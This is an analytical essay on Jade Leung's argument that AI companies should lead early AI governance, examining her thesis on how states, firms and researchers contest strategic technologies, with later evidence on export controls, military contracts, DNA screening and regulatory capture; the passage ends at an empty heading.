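# Jade Leung's argument that companies should lead early AI governance

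## What did Leung argue in 2018, and why did she think states were badly placed?

In 2018 Jade Leung, then a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, argued that AI laboratories should lead AI governance in its formative stage, the early period when the first rules and practices for a technology take shape. AI laboratories are the organisations, usually companies, that develop the most advanced AI models. AI governance means the norms, processes and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence, including government regulation, technical standards, industry codes, safety tests and companies' public promises. Who should lead it is an open question that matters most in the formative stage, and the usual answer is governments.

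Leung made the case in a talk at EA Global, a conference series of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The transcript, Leung's *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), was published on 8 April 2019. She most probably gave the talk in London. A questioner remarked that she had last spoken at EA Global a few months before, and Creighton's *Governing AI* (2018) describes her earlier talk at the San Francisco conference. The *EA Newsletter August 7, 2018* advertised a London conference for 26–28 October.

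Leung worked at GovAI, a small research group inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that took the name Center for the Governance of AI in 2018. The AI Summit London, a conference where she is a listed speaker, calls her a co-founder. Dafoe, the group's director, describes her in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* as one of two recently hired project managers on a team with five full-time researchers. Both descriptions can be true if "co-founder" means that she helped build the centre out of the earlier programme. By February 2019, she was its head of research and partnerships, according to Talks.cam's *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* (2019).

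AI governance was a young field, and in August 2018 Leung told Creighton that it had no sufficiently robust policy recommendations for the near term. The blurb for her San Francisco talk described private firms as the only prominent actors with a declared ambition to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), and raised the question of how such firms should be involved in governance. By the autumn she wanted them to lead. The timing was awkward because a few months earlier Google employees had protested in an open letter against selling AI to the government. The first question after the talk was about those employees.

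### Governance without a legislature

Leung began by defining governance, a word she thought people in the field used without quite knowing what they meant. She defined it as a set of norms, processes and institutions that channel the behaviour of some group of actors towards solving a collective action problem across borders. In a collective action problem, everybody would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason to hold back. For AI, she said the goal was something like robust, safe and beneficial development and deployment. She conceded that nobody knew how safe was safe enough, or who should get the benefits, so she added interim aims, such as avoiding a rigid system that cannot take in new information and including enough different voices.

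The functions of a governance system include setting rules and creating shared information, such as common benchmarks and measurements. They also include implementation, which means getting actors to commit to things and finding the resources to carry them out, and enforcement, which means making sure that they do what they committed to. Leung returned to shared information when someone asked why companies had not fixed biased algorithms. Part of her answer was that researchers still disagreed about what a fair result would be, and it is hard to press a company to meet an undefined target.

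Much of Leung's argument rests on this definition. If governance meant only legislation, states would lead it automatically. Once it includes benchmarks and commitments, a company can do quite a lot of it by writing rules for itself, publishing tests, making promises and submitting to audits. But a company cannot compel an unwilling rival, so the wider definition helps her argument least on enforcement.

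From here she put forward three propositions:

- States are ill-equipped to lead the formative stage of AI governance.
- AI laboratories are better suited to lead it, and perhaps better than anyone else.
- Laboratories can have reasons to lead in a prosocial way, and to some extent already do. (Prosocial is her word for conduct that serves the public good, whatever its motive.)

Leung based her proposition about motives on companies' self-interest. Companies that engage early can head off costly regulation, and they lose customers and staff when they anger the public. She argued that the pursuit of profit can lead companies to serve the public good, but did not claim that they are kind.

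### Why not states?

Leung accepted three reasons for the usual expectation that states will lead AI governance: they are the only legitimate political authorities, only they can legislate, and they have an explicit mandate to supply public goods that no one else will. But she argued that other facts undermine these reasons.

One of Leung's reasons is that states no longer have a monopoly on governing. Globalisation creates problems that extend beyond any single state's control, a gap she calls the scale mismatch. Meanwhile, multinational companies and civil society groups have begun to exercise authority of their own. A company's authority comes from market power and influence on public opinion instead of votes. She acknowledged that its legitimacy is debatable, but it still changes what people do. Of these two developments, only the scale mismatch makes states worse at governing, and they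 have long used treaties to address it, though these are slow and patchy.

Her next point, the pacing problem, is more specific to technology. She said that laws and regulations treat technology as fixed, while it actually changes quickly and often in jumps. A statute that defines a dangerous system by some measurable feature may be accurate when it passes, but become outdated when engineers find another way to build the same thing. A state that governs mainly by statute will therefore often be relying on outdated laws.

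Governments' slowness matters more because they can't foresee how emerging technologies will develop. To govern such technologies well, Leung argued, an institution needs enough in-house expertise to understand what kind of uncertainty it faces, and governments "are not the most technology-literate institutions". So they tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late.

She was less dismissive of the state's abilities elsewhere. In a workshop at EA Global the same year, Leung and Baum, in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, discussed whether people worried about AI should talk to the American national security agencies. Some people thought these agencies could do little with the technology themselves. Leung leaned towards their being more competent than people think. This is not quite a contradiction, since an agency may be good at acquiring AI and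 bad at writing rules for it. Her worry in the workshop was about motive. She saw far more precedent for such agencies hearing a warning about AI as a hint about military advantage than for their taking the warning as a warning. (Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that they are not monolithic and that people inside them vary widely.)

Leung left that worry out of the talk, though it would have strengthened her argument. In the talk, she described states as well-intentioned but lacking the means. At the workshop, her concern was that at least one part of the American state has the means and may use them for the nation against everyone else. A state's mandate to serve its own public doesn't extend to solving a global problem, so she conceded more about public goods than her own views required.

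### What laboratories have

Leung's case for laboratories is largely that they have the strengths states lack. She observed that major breakthroughs had come from private companies, privately funded nonprofits, or academic groups with strong links to industry. People at the frontier have the expertise in-house and get information as it arrives. Her answer to the pacing problem is that they can therefore see the plausible paths slightly before others do and design mechanisms that adapt to them, which she thought no other actor could do.

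On the scale mismatch, Leung pointed out that multinational companies have global supply chains, talent pools and markets from the start. They already work at local, national and transnational levels, almost effortlessly compared with other institutions.

Leung's point about information is persuasive, at least for 2018, but her point about scale is weaker than it looks. A laboratory with offices on four continents can apply one safety rule in all of them, which a national regulator can't easily do. But she defines the problem as one of collective action, and the hard part of that is getting competitors to hold back together. A company's global reach covers only its own products and staff. It has no more authority over its rivals than a state has over its neighbours, and arguably less, since states are at least used to making treaties.

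### From "able" to "should"

Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI creates a collective action problem across borders, and someone has to lead the first attempts to govern it.
2. Whoever leads in the formative stage needs current knowledge of the technology, the speed to adapt, and reach across borders.
3. States are short of all three, although they have a public mandate.
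4. AI laboratories have all three, to a greater degree than anyone else.
5. Laboratories have reasons to govern prosocially, or outsiders can give them such reasons.
6. So laboratories are able to lead well and can be motivated to do it.
7. In the formative stage, ability and motive count for more than a democratic mandate.
8. If laboratories show what workable governance looks like, others will follow.
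9. Therefore laboratories should lead the formative stage.

Leung spent most of the talk arguing that companies are "able and motivated" to lead early AI governance, but that does not establish that they should. A drug company knows more about its new drug than any regulator does, yet few people conclude that the company should decide whether to approve it. Leung's conclusion also depends on the judgement that ability outweighs a mandate, which she made explicit only when a questioner objected that laboratories are not democratic. She answered that one could plausibly give up some democratic features for an institution that moves faster and designs better mechanisms. Someone could accept every factual claim in the talk and still reject that value judgement.

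Leung spends only one sentence, near the end of the talk, on the assumption that others will follow, though two of her earlier examples support it. Companies that make synthetic DNA voluntarily began screening customers' orders for malicious uses, and screening became US policy a couple of years after most of them were doing it. IBM and another firm (the transcript has "RSI Security", presumably RSA) did early work on strong encryption that for the most part became the American standard and then spread through world markets. In the DNA case, the important follower was a state. If that is the general pattern, company leadership delays the state's role rather than replacing it, and the pacing problem returns as soon as the voluntary practice becomes law.

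Leung doubted that other companies would follow without a law. Asked why Google had backed away from government work while Microsoft had not, she said that some companies plausibly care about such questions and others do not, "and they can get away with it". She expected a few companies to lead and the rest to follow if they had to. She did see ways for good practice to spread within the industry. In her view, DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought, had changed how Google thought about safety because it was such an attractive purchase. She also thought that only a handful of laboratories were critically important, which makes persuasion a smaller task but also means that a single refusal among them could do a lot of damage.

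Leung's conclusion is narrower than the title of her talk suggests. She said that companies are not sufficient and that their incentives can diverge from the public good. They cannot pass legislation, and an outside body, such as a civil society organisation, is often needed to monitor whether they keep their commitments. She wanted a formative stage that is "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable". She did not say how anyone would know that this stage was over. In the questions, she admitted that she had no answer to what people could do if the laboratories went the wrong way, so public accountability remained an aim without a mechanism to achieve it.

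### What readers objected to

The transcript also appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, where several readers disagreed with Leung. One accused her of making a straw man of regulation. This critic wrote that regulation need not consist of strict limits, because society and government can set high-level principles and let experts fill in the detail. The critic added that rules can focus on outcomes, leaving a company free to act as it likes if it demonstrates suitable precautions, or can make senior people in the industry legally responsible. The critic's British examples were the nuclear regulator, ONR, and "HEFA", presumably the HFEA, which oversees fertility treatment and embryo research.

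This objection weakens Leung's version of the pacing problem, which depends on laws that assume technology stays the same. A rule requiring companies to show that their technology is safe does not make that assumption. But the objection does not answer her point about expertise, because regulators still have to judge whether a company's demonstration is any good. It also does not address the scale mismatch, since both British regulators are national bodies. The critic concluded only that industry may take a lead and that governments can play a role of similar importance.

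Another reader disputed Leung's claim, which she had offered as common ground, that states are the only legitimate political authorities. The reader claimed that philosophers have largely given up trying to justify a special right of governments to coerce, and recommended Michael Huemer's book *The Problem of Political Authority*. On this view, good laws justify a government, not the other way round. The reader added that a company earns its standing from customers who freely choose it. In the reader's example, a big shipping firm deserves a say in port standards because everyone who hired it has implicitly endorsed its expertise.

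Even if this objection is right, it affects only Leung's wording. She had conceded that states are legitimate as a point against her own case, so her case is easier to make if they are not. The shipping example might even help her defend company authority, but only to a limited extent. Customers endorse a firm's skill at serving them, and many of the people an unsafe AI system could harm will never have bought anything from the laboratory that made it.

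A third commenter suggested self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that make rules for their members, as a natural extension of her position. These organisations would at least give willing companies a way to bind one another.

The most important reply came from a colleague called Markus, after a reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with the talk two or three years later. This was almost certainly Markus Anderljung, since he was GovAI's head of operations and policy engagement when he posted its 2018 annual report on the same forum. He mentions the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for AI legislation, so he wrote the reply that year or soon after.

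He called his points quick takes and guessed that others at GovAI might disagree. AI policy had become much more prominent in politics and the media, he wrote, companies and governments were both under more pressure to act, and people understood better what sensible policy looked like. All this moved him away from the view that states are ill-equipped, in so far as the formative stage was still going on, and away from the view that laboratories are the best leaders. Governments were going to act in any case, so it made sense to try to steer them. (On motives, he agreed that companies have some prosocial incentives but was not sure that these outweigh the others.)

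Leung may still have been right in 2018, but her premises about states described conditions at the time, which a few years of political attention could change.

Markus also no longer found it helpful to think of AI governance as one thing, and expected to give different answers in different areas. He thought companies were probably best placed to help develop standards that later inform legislation, but he would not expect them to be best placed to work out how the United States should update its antitrust law. Leung had treated who should lead on AI governance as a single question. If Markus is right, it has to be asked separately for each area, with more weight on conflicts of interest in some than in others.

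## What does her research on earlier technologies say about companies and states?

In her talk, Leung recommended that companies go first. The following July she submitted a doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), on the different question of who ends up in control. She studied how the American government, companies and researchers had struggled over earlier technologies, and used the pattern to forecast the politics of AI. She predicted that the state would increasingly constrain AI companies, though some commentators at the time thought they were too big to regulate.

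Leung studied what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, could create vast wealth and could substantially affect national security. Governments, companies and researchers therefore all want influence over them. Leung argued that the resulting politics follow a regular pattern, so the history of older technologies is some guide to AI.

### How the model works

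The model has three actors, each with fixed goals. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom Leung defines as people in universities and non-profit institutions, want to do research, whether for prestige, money or knowledge.

How far the state, firms and researchers each get their way depends on research funding, the ability to push the technology forward, the law, and public concern. All three can push the technology forward to some extent, but each of the other factors helps some of them and constrains others. The state and firms have money for research, which researchers depend on. The state makes laws that firms and researchers have to work within. Public concern constrains governments because they need votes, and firms because they need customers and staff, while researchers can use it by speaking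 for the public.

The technology then passes through three phases:

1. **Emergence.** Scientists make a cluster of discoveries. The government pays for most of the early research because private investors find it too risky.
2. **Commercialisation.** Companies see products in the research, and money and expertise move to them. The technology spreads abroad, armed forces take an interest, and people begin to worry about misuse.
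3. **Contestation.** A few firms come to dominate the market. Typically an accident or attack then frightens the public, the state brings in restrictive rules, and its quarrels with firms get worse.

The state, firms and researchers all depend on one another, but they also come into conflict. The state increasingly needs firms' technology as its own laboratories fall behind. But firms want to sell to the whole world, while the state wants to keep the technology from its adversaries. Firms may also anger the public by selling to the military. Researchers get their early funding from the state, which later tries to limit what they publish and whom they work with. Firms gradually take over the funding, and researchers may then object to what the firms do with the results.

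As a technology matures, the state therefore loses its lead in money and knowledge but gains legal power. Leung argues that legislators have more power over a mature industry because it has definite products and companies to target. This qualifies the pacing problem, which counted heavily against states in her talk. Law may lag badly behind a new technology but still catch up once the industry is established.

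### Three American histories

To find comparisons for AI, Leung rated seven technologies on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use. She excluded nuclear technology because its uses are too narrow, and microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low. Biotechnology and cryptography (the science of codes and secure communication) scored high on all three criteria, and aerospace came close. She studied these three technologies in the United States, which led in many important technologies for much of the twentieth century and where the industries had had time to mature.

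These three cases are not an independent test of the model. Leung built it from existing scholarship and "general intuition", then refined it as she worked through the histories, so we should expect it to fit them fairly well. All three also come from one country, so they can't show whether a weaker state, or one with a different relationship to business, would behave the same way.

Even with that caveat, the results are informative. Leung expected seven changes in the relationships between the actors, and four appeared in every case.

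| Expected change as the technology matures | Where Leung found it |
|---|---|
| The state depends more on firms' technology | All three cases |
| The state does more to stop firms spreading technology | All three cases |
| Firms face public anger for selling to the state | Cryptography only |
| The state does less to support research | All three cases |
| The state does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Biotechnology and cryptography |
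| Firms do more to support research | All three cases |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Biotechnology only |

In all three industries, firms gained research funding and technical capacity while the state's share of the funding shrank. The state also tried harder to stop the technology from spreading, for different reasons each time. Fear of China led to tighter rules on exporting satellites. In biotechnology, laws passed after the 2001 anthrax attacks limited which foreign researchers could do certain work. In cryptography, the state feared foreign espionage and, later, that encryption would prevent intelligence agencies from reading messages.

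But the table records only whether a conflict grew, not who won it. In cryptography, firms mostly won. They obtained looser export controls in the 1990s, and in 2015 the White House gave up on legislation that would give the government access to encrypted devices. So the histories are better evidence that states will try to restrict a technology than that they will succeed.

Public anger was a much weaker force than Leung had expected. Aerospace firms escaped it because people took for granted that they worked for the government, and firms working on defences against biological weapons escaped it because few people had heard of them. Cryptography shows the difference within a single industry. After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, Apple and Google strengthened their encryption and publicly resisted the government. Less visible companies had quietly given the agencies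 access to undersea cables. The security firm RSA had reportedly taken $10 million from the National Security Agency to make a weak random-number generator a default part of its products. (This is probably the company whose early work on encryption Leung had cited in the talk as an example of leadership.)

Leung attributed most of the misfits to factors the model had left out. Besides the visibility of firms, it matters whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project, and whether the industry needs the government as a customer. Aerospace was military from the start and still depends on public contracts, which gave the state unusual power over it. She classed AI as a civilian technology, and AI companies in 2019 had plenty of private customers. In both respects AI looks more like biotechnology than aerospace, which should make the state slower to take control. Leung thought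 this plausible but said that three cases were too few to test it.

### Export controls

She expected the US government to use export controls to keep AI from America's adversaries, above all China. These controls are legal limits on sending technology, or knowledge of it, to foreign countries or people. She saw a November 2018 Commerce Department notice about possible controls on "emerging technologies" as an early sign of such controls. The notice's longest section covered AI, from neural networks to chips.

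Leung doubted that export controls would work well for AI. They had failed to stop the spread of cryptographic software, and she expected AI companies and researchers to resist them. Much of this reasoning came from an article she was writing with Fischer and Dafoe, *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), which discussed the problem in the context of China's rise and a growing belief that "business as usual" would not preserve America's lead. In her thesis, Leung cites the article for the point that a government must weigh any gain in security against the economic and political harm, since AI firms sell and researchers collaborate across borders.

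The law firm MassPoint PLLC observed that the Commerce Department had not followed the notice with matching controls, perhaps because emerging technologies are so hard to define. Meanwhile, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, whose main conclusion was that chipmaking equipment was likely to be a highly effective point of control. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of both advanced chips and the machines that make them.

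This supports both Leung's forecast and her doubts about software. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), she had said that export controls used to work relatively well on things one could touch and see. Chips fit that description. Awkwardly, though, she had excluded microprocessors from her study as having little relevance to security.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the US government used export controls on AI models themselves in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that June had asked only for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed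 any licensing requirement. OpenAI, another leading laboratory, also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

Leung correctly predicted which instrument the government would use and that it would have the political will to use it, but the purpose may be different. She expected a barrier at the national border to keep technology from adversaries. Making a company withdraw its models and letting them return 19 days later looks more like deciding when it may release a product. The government's aims are hard to establish because, according to The Information, it was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November. If the aim was to control releases, the government went further than she forecast.

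She also underestimated how well the tool could work on software. A government can't recall an encryption program once people have copied it. But if a laboratory runs a model on its own computers, a government with authority over the laboratory can order it to shut the model off for everyone.

### Working with the military

Leung next predicted that AI firms would divide over whether to sell to the state for defence. Her main example of refusal was Google. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Over 4,000 employees signed the protest letter mentioned after Leung's talk, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud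 contract, partly because of those principles.

Leung disagreed with the many people who took this as a sign that Silicon Valley would keep its distance from the military. Judging from history, she thought the state would find willing suppliers among firms the public hardly noticed, even if a few prominent companies refused. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, had already won an AI contract worth $886 million, and Anduril, a young defence company, had started work on Project Maven.

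Leung was right that the state would find companies willing to sell to it, but these came to include the prominent ones. In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote in a company post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google is no less visible than it was in 2018, so visibility can't explain why it dropped the commitment.

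By 2026 the disagreement was over the terms of sale. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon but refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. This is a division of a kind, but Leung's categories of willing and unwilling firms don't describe it well, because a company can want the work, refuse part of it and be punished by the state for refusing.

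### The influence of researchers

Leung predicted that AI researchers' influence would decline, although the protest over Project Maven had made them look powerful. In her model, researchers matter most early on, when progress depends on new ideas. Later, firms have the money and the technical capacity, and the state starts to restrict what researchers may publish and where they may work. She noted that other protests in 2018 had already failed. Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government customers, and Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities, although employees at both companies objected.

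Leung's evidence doesn't quite match her model, because she defined researchers as people in universities and non-profits, yet most of her examples from AI are about employees of large companies. Academics could lose influence while a laboratory's own staff, whom the company needs to build its next AI model, gain it. She recognised that a shortage of talent gave AI researchers leverage, but thought this leverage would weaken as the supply of talent grew.

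Employees have since had mixed success in influencing their companies. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost the whole staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. They had more power than the Google protesters, but used it to restore the company's management rather than restrain it. Google, which had given way to its protesters in 2018, dismissed 28 workers in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

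The resignations of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, then quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

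In Leung's terms, Coxon turned public concern into a resource, as researchers supposedly can. But people who resign give up their influence inside the company, usually after failing to get their way. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to resign too. If many do, the laboratories will have fewer internal critics, and any gain in safety will have to come through public opinion and the state. The prediction looks roughly right about influence within companies but too pessimistic about researchers' ability to get a public hearing.

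Leung cautioned that she had deliberately made all these forecasts conservative, extending old patterns without allowing for exceptions, and that AI might be an exception. A single company could become rich enough to escape the usual limits. Rivalry with China could let the state direct industry far more successfully than before, or researchers could become an organised political force. These concerns are reasonable, but together they allow for the opposite of nearly everything she predicted. She also gave no dates, which makes the forecasts easier to confirm than to refute.

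### Where the thesis and the talk disagree

The two works fit together quite well as a sequence. Companies have the most freedom in the commercialisation phase, when they have more money and knowledge than the state and the state has not yet turned to the law. Leung thought AI had been in that phase since 2013, so she called for companies to lead while they still had the chance. The state's later power does not contradict her view that it is ill-equipped, because officials may be able to block an export without knowing how to write a good safety rule.

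Her talk and thesis are harder to reconcile on companies' motives. In the talk, she argued for trusting companies partly because they lose customers and staff when they anger the public. In the thesis, she found that public anger barely affects less visible firms, and she predicted that researchers would lose influence. If so, two of the pressures meant to keep companies prosocial are uneven or weakening. The threat of regulation, which comes from the state, remains.

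The talk and the thesis also describe different outcomes. In the talk, laboratories demonstrate good governance and others follow. In the thesis, the state acts because it fears a rival or because something has gone wrong, and it uses the tools it already has. Nothing in that process ensures that the state will adopt what the companies have learned. Leung ended the thesis by asking whether well-timed action could avoid the most damaging conflicts, and left the question open.

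Her remarks on the Future of Life Institute podcast, also from July 2019, are closer to the thesis. She said it was "not sufficient to have companies governing themselves" and that governments would eventually have to turn some voluntary practices into law. She thought it was too early for detailed rules and wanted governments to use the time to build expertise. She worried that they would otherwise wait for a public scare and then regulate in haste, which is how most of the substantial regulation in her case studies came about.

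Leung was still fairly hopeful about influencing companies. Consumers could influence them, but only slowly, because so many people have to act together. She thought employees were somewhat more efficient, though her thesis gave reasons to expect less of them in future. She wanted people to reward companies for moving in the right direction instead of dismissing every effort as "ethics washing", and she wanted civil society groups to check that companies did what they said. It helped that the founders of some laboratories sounded sincere about safety, but she did not consider their goodwill robust enough to rely on.

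Leung also criticised her own community for concentrating on a few private laboratories. There were good reasons to work with the people building the technology, but she suspected that the laboratories also appealed because they were nimble and full of familiar, like-minded people. She warned against "putting all our eggs in a couple of very, very limited baskets". The community gave governments much less attention, although she forecast that they would soon matter much more. She wasn't sure what to recommend instead, but she did not want everyone to join the discussions at the United Nations, where she saw a lot of noise and very little signal.

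## Would companies that lead serve the public or themselves?

Expertise and global reach help the public only if companies use them for the public's benefit. Leung thought the pursuit of profit could lead companies to do so, partly because regulation can be costly.

American biotechnology companies had run into blanket bans on some products, lost sales to export controls and fought expensive lawsuits. Leung thought they would have saved money by engaging with the rule-makers earlier. To head off a law, a company has to do much of what the law would have required. If the state wants public goods, the company will end up reducing the harm it does to others.

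For AI she put more weight on public opinion, but her thesis found that pressure uneven, so more depends on the threat of regulation.

She also pointed out that companies need a functioning world to make money in. This is probably her weakest argument, because companies face the same collective action problem that she wanted governance to solve. A laboratory that slows down for safety bears the whole burden of doing so, while everyone shares the benefit, and it may expect a rival to carry on regardless.

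Finally, Leung argued that companies already do a lot of governing that isn't called governance, such as publishing their carbon footprints. Two of her examples, DNA synthesis and encryption, are specific enough to check.

### Screening DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could ask for parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen customers and the sequences they ordered. The US health department published guidance on screening in October 2010. Leung was therefore right that the companies acted before the government. But the guidance was voluntary, and when she described screening as US state policy in 2018, no federal law required companies to do it.

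The government later tried to give screening more force through a White House framework of April 2024, which would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screened. This put pressure on sellers through their customers, so it would not have affected a company that sold only to private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. More than fifteen years after the companies had agreed on their protocol, the United States still had no rule that bound every seller.

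Voluntary screening was also easy to evade. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at MIT, reported in 2024 that they had ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had shipped them. Because the fragments were disguised, this tested how good the screening was, not whether companies kept their word, though a terrorist would use a disguise too.

A case from 2025 gives Leung's argument more support. Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, then worked with the software's makers on a patch that caught about 97% of the most worrying sequences. A legislature would be unlikely to do that in a few months. But the patch has no effect on sellers that don't screen, and skipping screening saves them money.

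### Who set the encryption standards?

Leung's own thesis tells a less flattering story about encryption than her talk did. In the 1970s the US standards bureau, now called NIST, asked for candidates for a national encryption standard, and IBM submitted a cipher. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, insisted on changes before the bureau adopted it in 1977. Leung reports that IBM cut the length of the key by more than half, and that many people suspected the agency of wanting a cipher it could break. In 1998 campaigners broke it by brute force with a machine that cost less than $250,000. (The agency's other changes, to the cipher's internal tables, turned out to protect it against an attack that was still secret at the time.)

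The next standard, for digital signatures, went further against industry's wishes. NIST first proposed the RSA algorithm, which most of the market already used. The NSA and the FBI objected, and in 1994 NIST adopted the NSA's alternative, although the great majority of the more than 100 responses to it were critical.

After that the NSA worked in secret. It got a weak random-number generator into a NIST standard, and this was the generator that RSA reportedly took money to build into its products. Two Microsoft researchers had shown in 2007 that the generator was vulnerable, six years before Snowden's leaks revealed what the agency had been doing. (The thesis connects it with a different standard, SHA-3.)

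Companies supplied much of the expertise, as Leung said in the talk. But a government body chose the standard, and an intelligence agency pressured that body, so this case is a poor example of companies leading while the state follows.

The profit motive also gave companies a reason to defend strong encryption, because buyers wanted it and companies expected to lose foreign sales if the government weakened it. An AI laboratory's customers have less reason to pay to protect strangers, who may be the people a dangerous model would harm, so DNA screening is the closer comparison.

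### When a voluntary standard replaces a law

When companies adopt their own rules to make a stricter law less likely, economists call it pre-emptive self-regulation. Whether the public gains depends on what it gives up in return.

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. Adopting a voluntary standard would cost the company 30 and cut that chance to 20%. The law would remove 80 units of harm, and the standard would remove 25. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the standard.

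| | No standard | Voluntary standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 20% |
| Company's expected cost | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 50 |
| Expected harm removed | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 25 = 36 |

The company adopts the standard because it saves 10. The standard reduces harm for the reason Leung gave, but the public is still worse off by 12. With these odds, the public gains only if the standard removes more than 40 units, half of what the law would have removed. The company has no incentive to go that far, because it cares about the 20% and not about the 25.

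Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), are more optimistic. In their model, people who want a law must pay to organise and campaign for it, and a company can persuade them not to by doing enough voluntarily. They accept only if they prefer the voluntary measures to paying for a campaign. The economists give conditions under which everyone then gains, taking campaign costs into account. In the invented example, supporters of the law would be better off accepting the standard if that saved them more than 12 in campaign costs. The paper also has data that support Leung's argument. Toxic emissions fell faster in American states where membership of conservation groups had grown, which suggests that a stronger threat of regulation changes behaviour.

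But the model relies on people knowing what they are getting. The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster ruined its reputation. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The programme did not punish members who broke its codes, so a heavy polluter could join and benefit from its reputation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members.

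The threat of regulation works best when the state is competent. This is awkward for Leung, whose case for company leadership starts from the proposition that governments understand AI poorly. If they understand it as poorly as she says, they will struggle to tell a standard that removes 40 units of harm from one that removes 5. A company under threat of regulation then needs only to look responsible to officials, which may cost it much less than being responsible.

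### Influence and capture

A company that leads on governance will also influence the laws that come later. Some people call all such influence regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition includes even a company that persuades a ministry not to adopt a rule that would have made everyone less safe.

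A narrower definition is more useful here. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. Influence that leads to good policy therefore isn't capture. The drawback is that applying this definition requires knowing what the public interest is, and when they asked experts for the goals of AI regulation, they got 14 different answers.

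Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans. The interviewees came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers see as the problem and as sensible solutions, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13. Influence over academia, for example through research funding, came up in ten, and control of information, such as withholding details of how a model was trained, came up in nine.

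These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up, not how much policy it changed, and company staff might have described things differently. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Few worried about capture in the older sense, in which big companies welcome strict rules that keep out smaller competitors.

The result on agenda-setting matters most for Leung's argument, because setting an example for others to follow is a form of agenda-setting. Several of the experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were becoming the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them further investment and force competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not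 always harmful, since copying a company's good practice is good policy. But a bad practice can become law just as easily, and the officials who copy it may not know that it is bad.

The other evidence on these channels is mixed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. That gives companies some influence over which questions get studied, though it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper says policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency, but also that the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

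Companies' written comments to officials look less worrying than people had expected. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American policy proposals and requests for information related to AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for a given length of comment, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This suggests that companies were not using their comments to bury officials in technical material. The finding is less reassuring about private meetings, where companies have less need to cite sources.

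### Lobbying and elections

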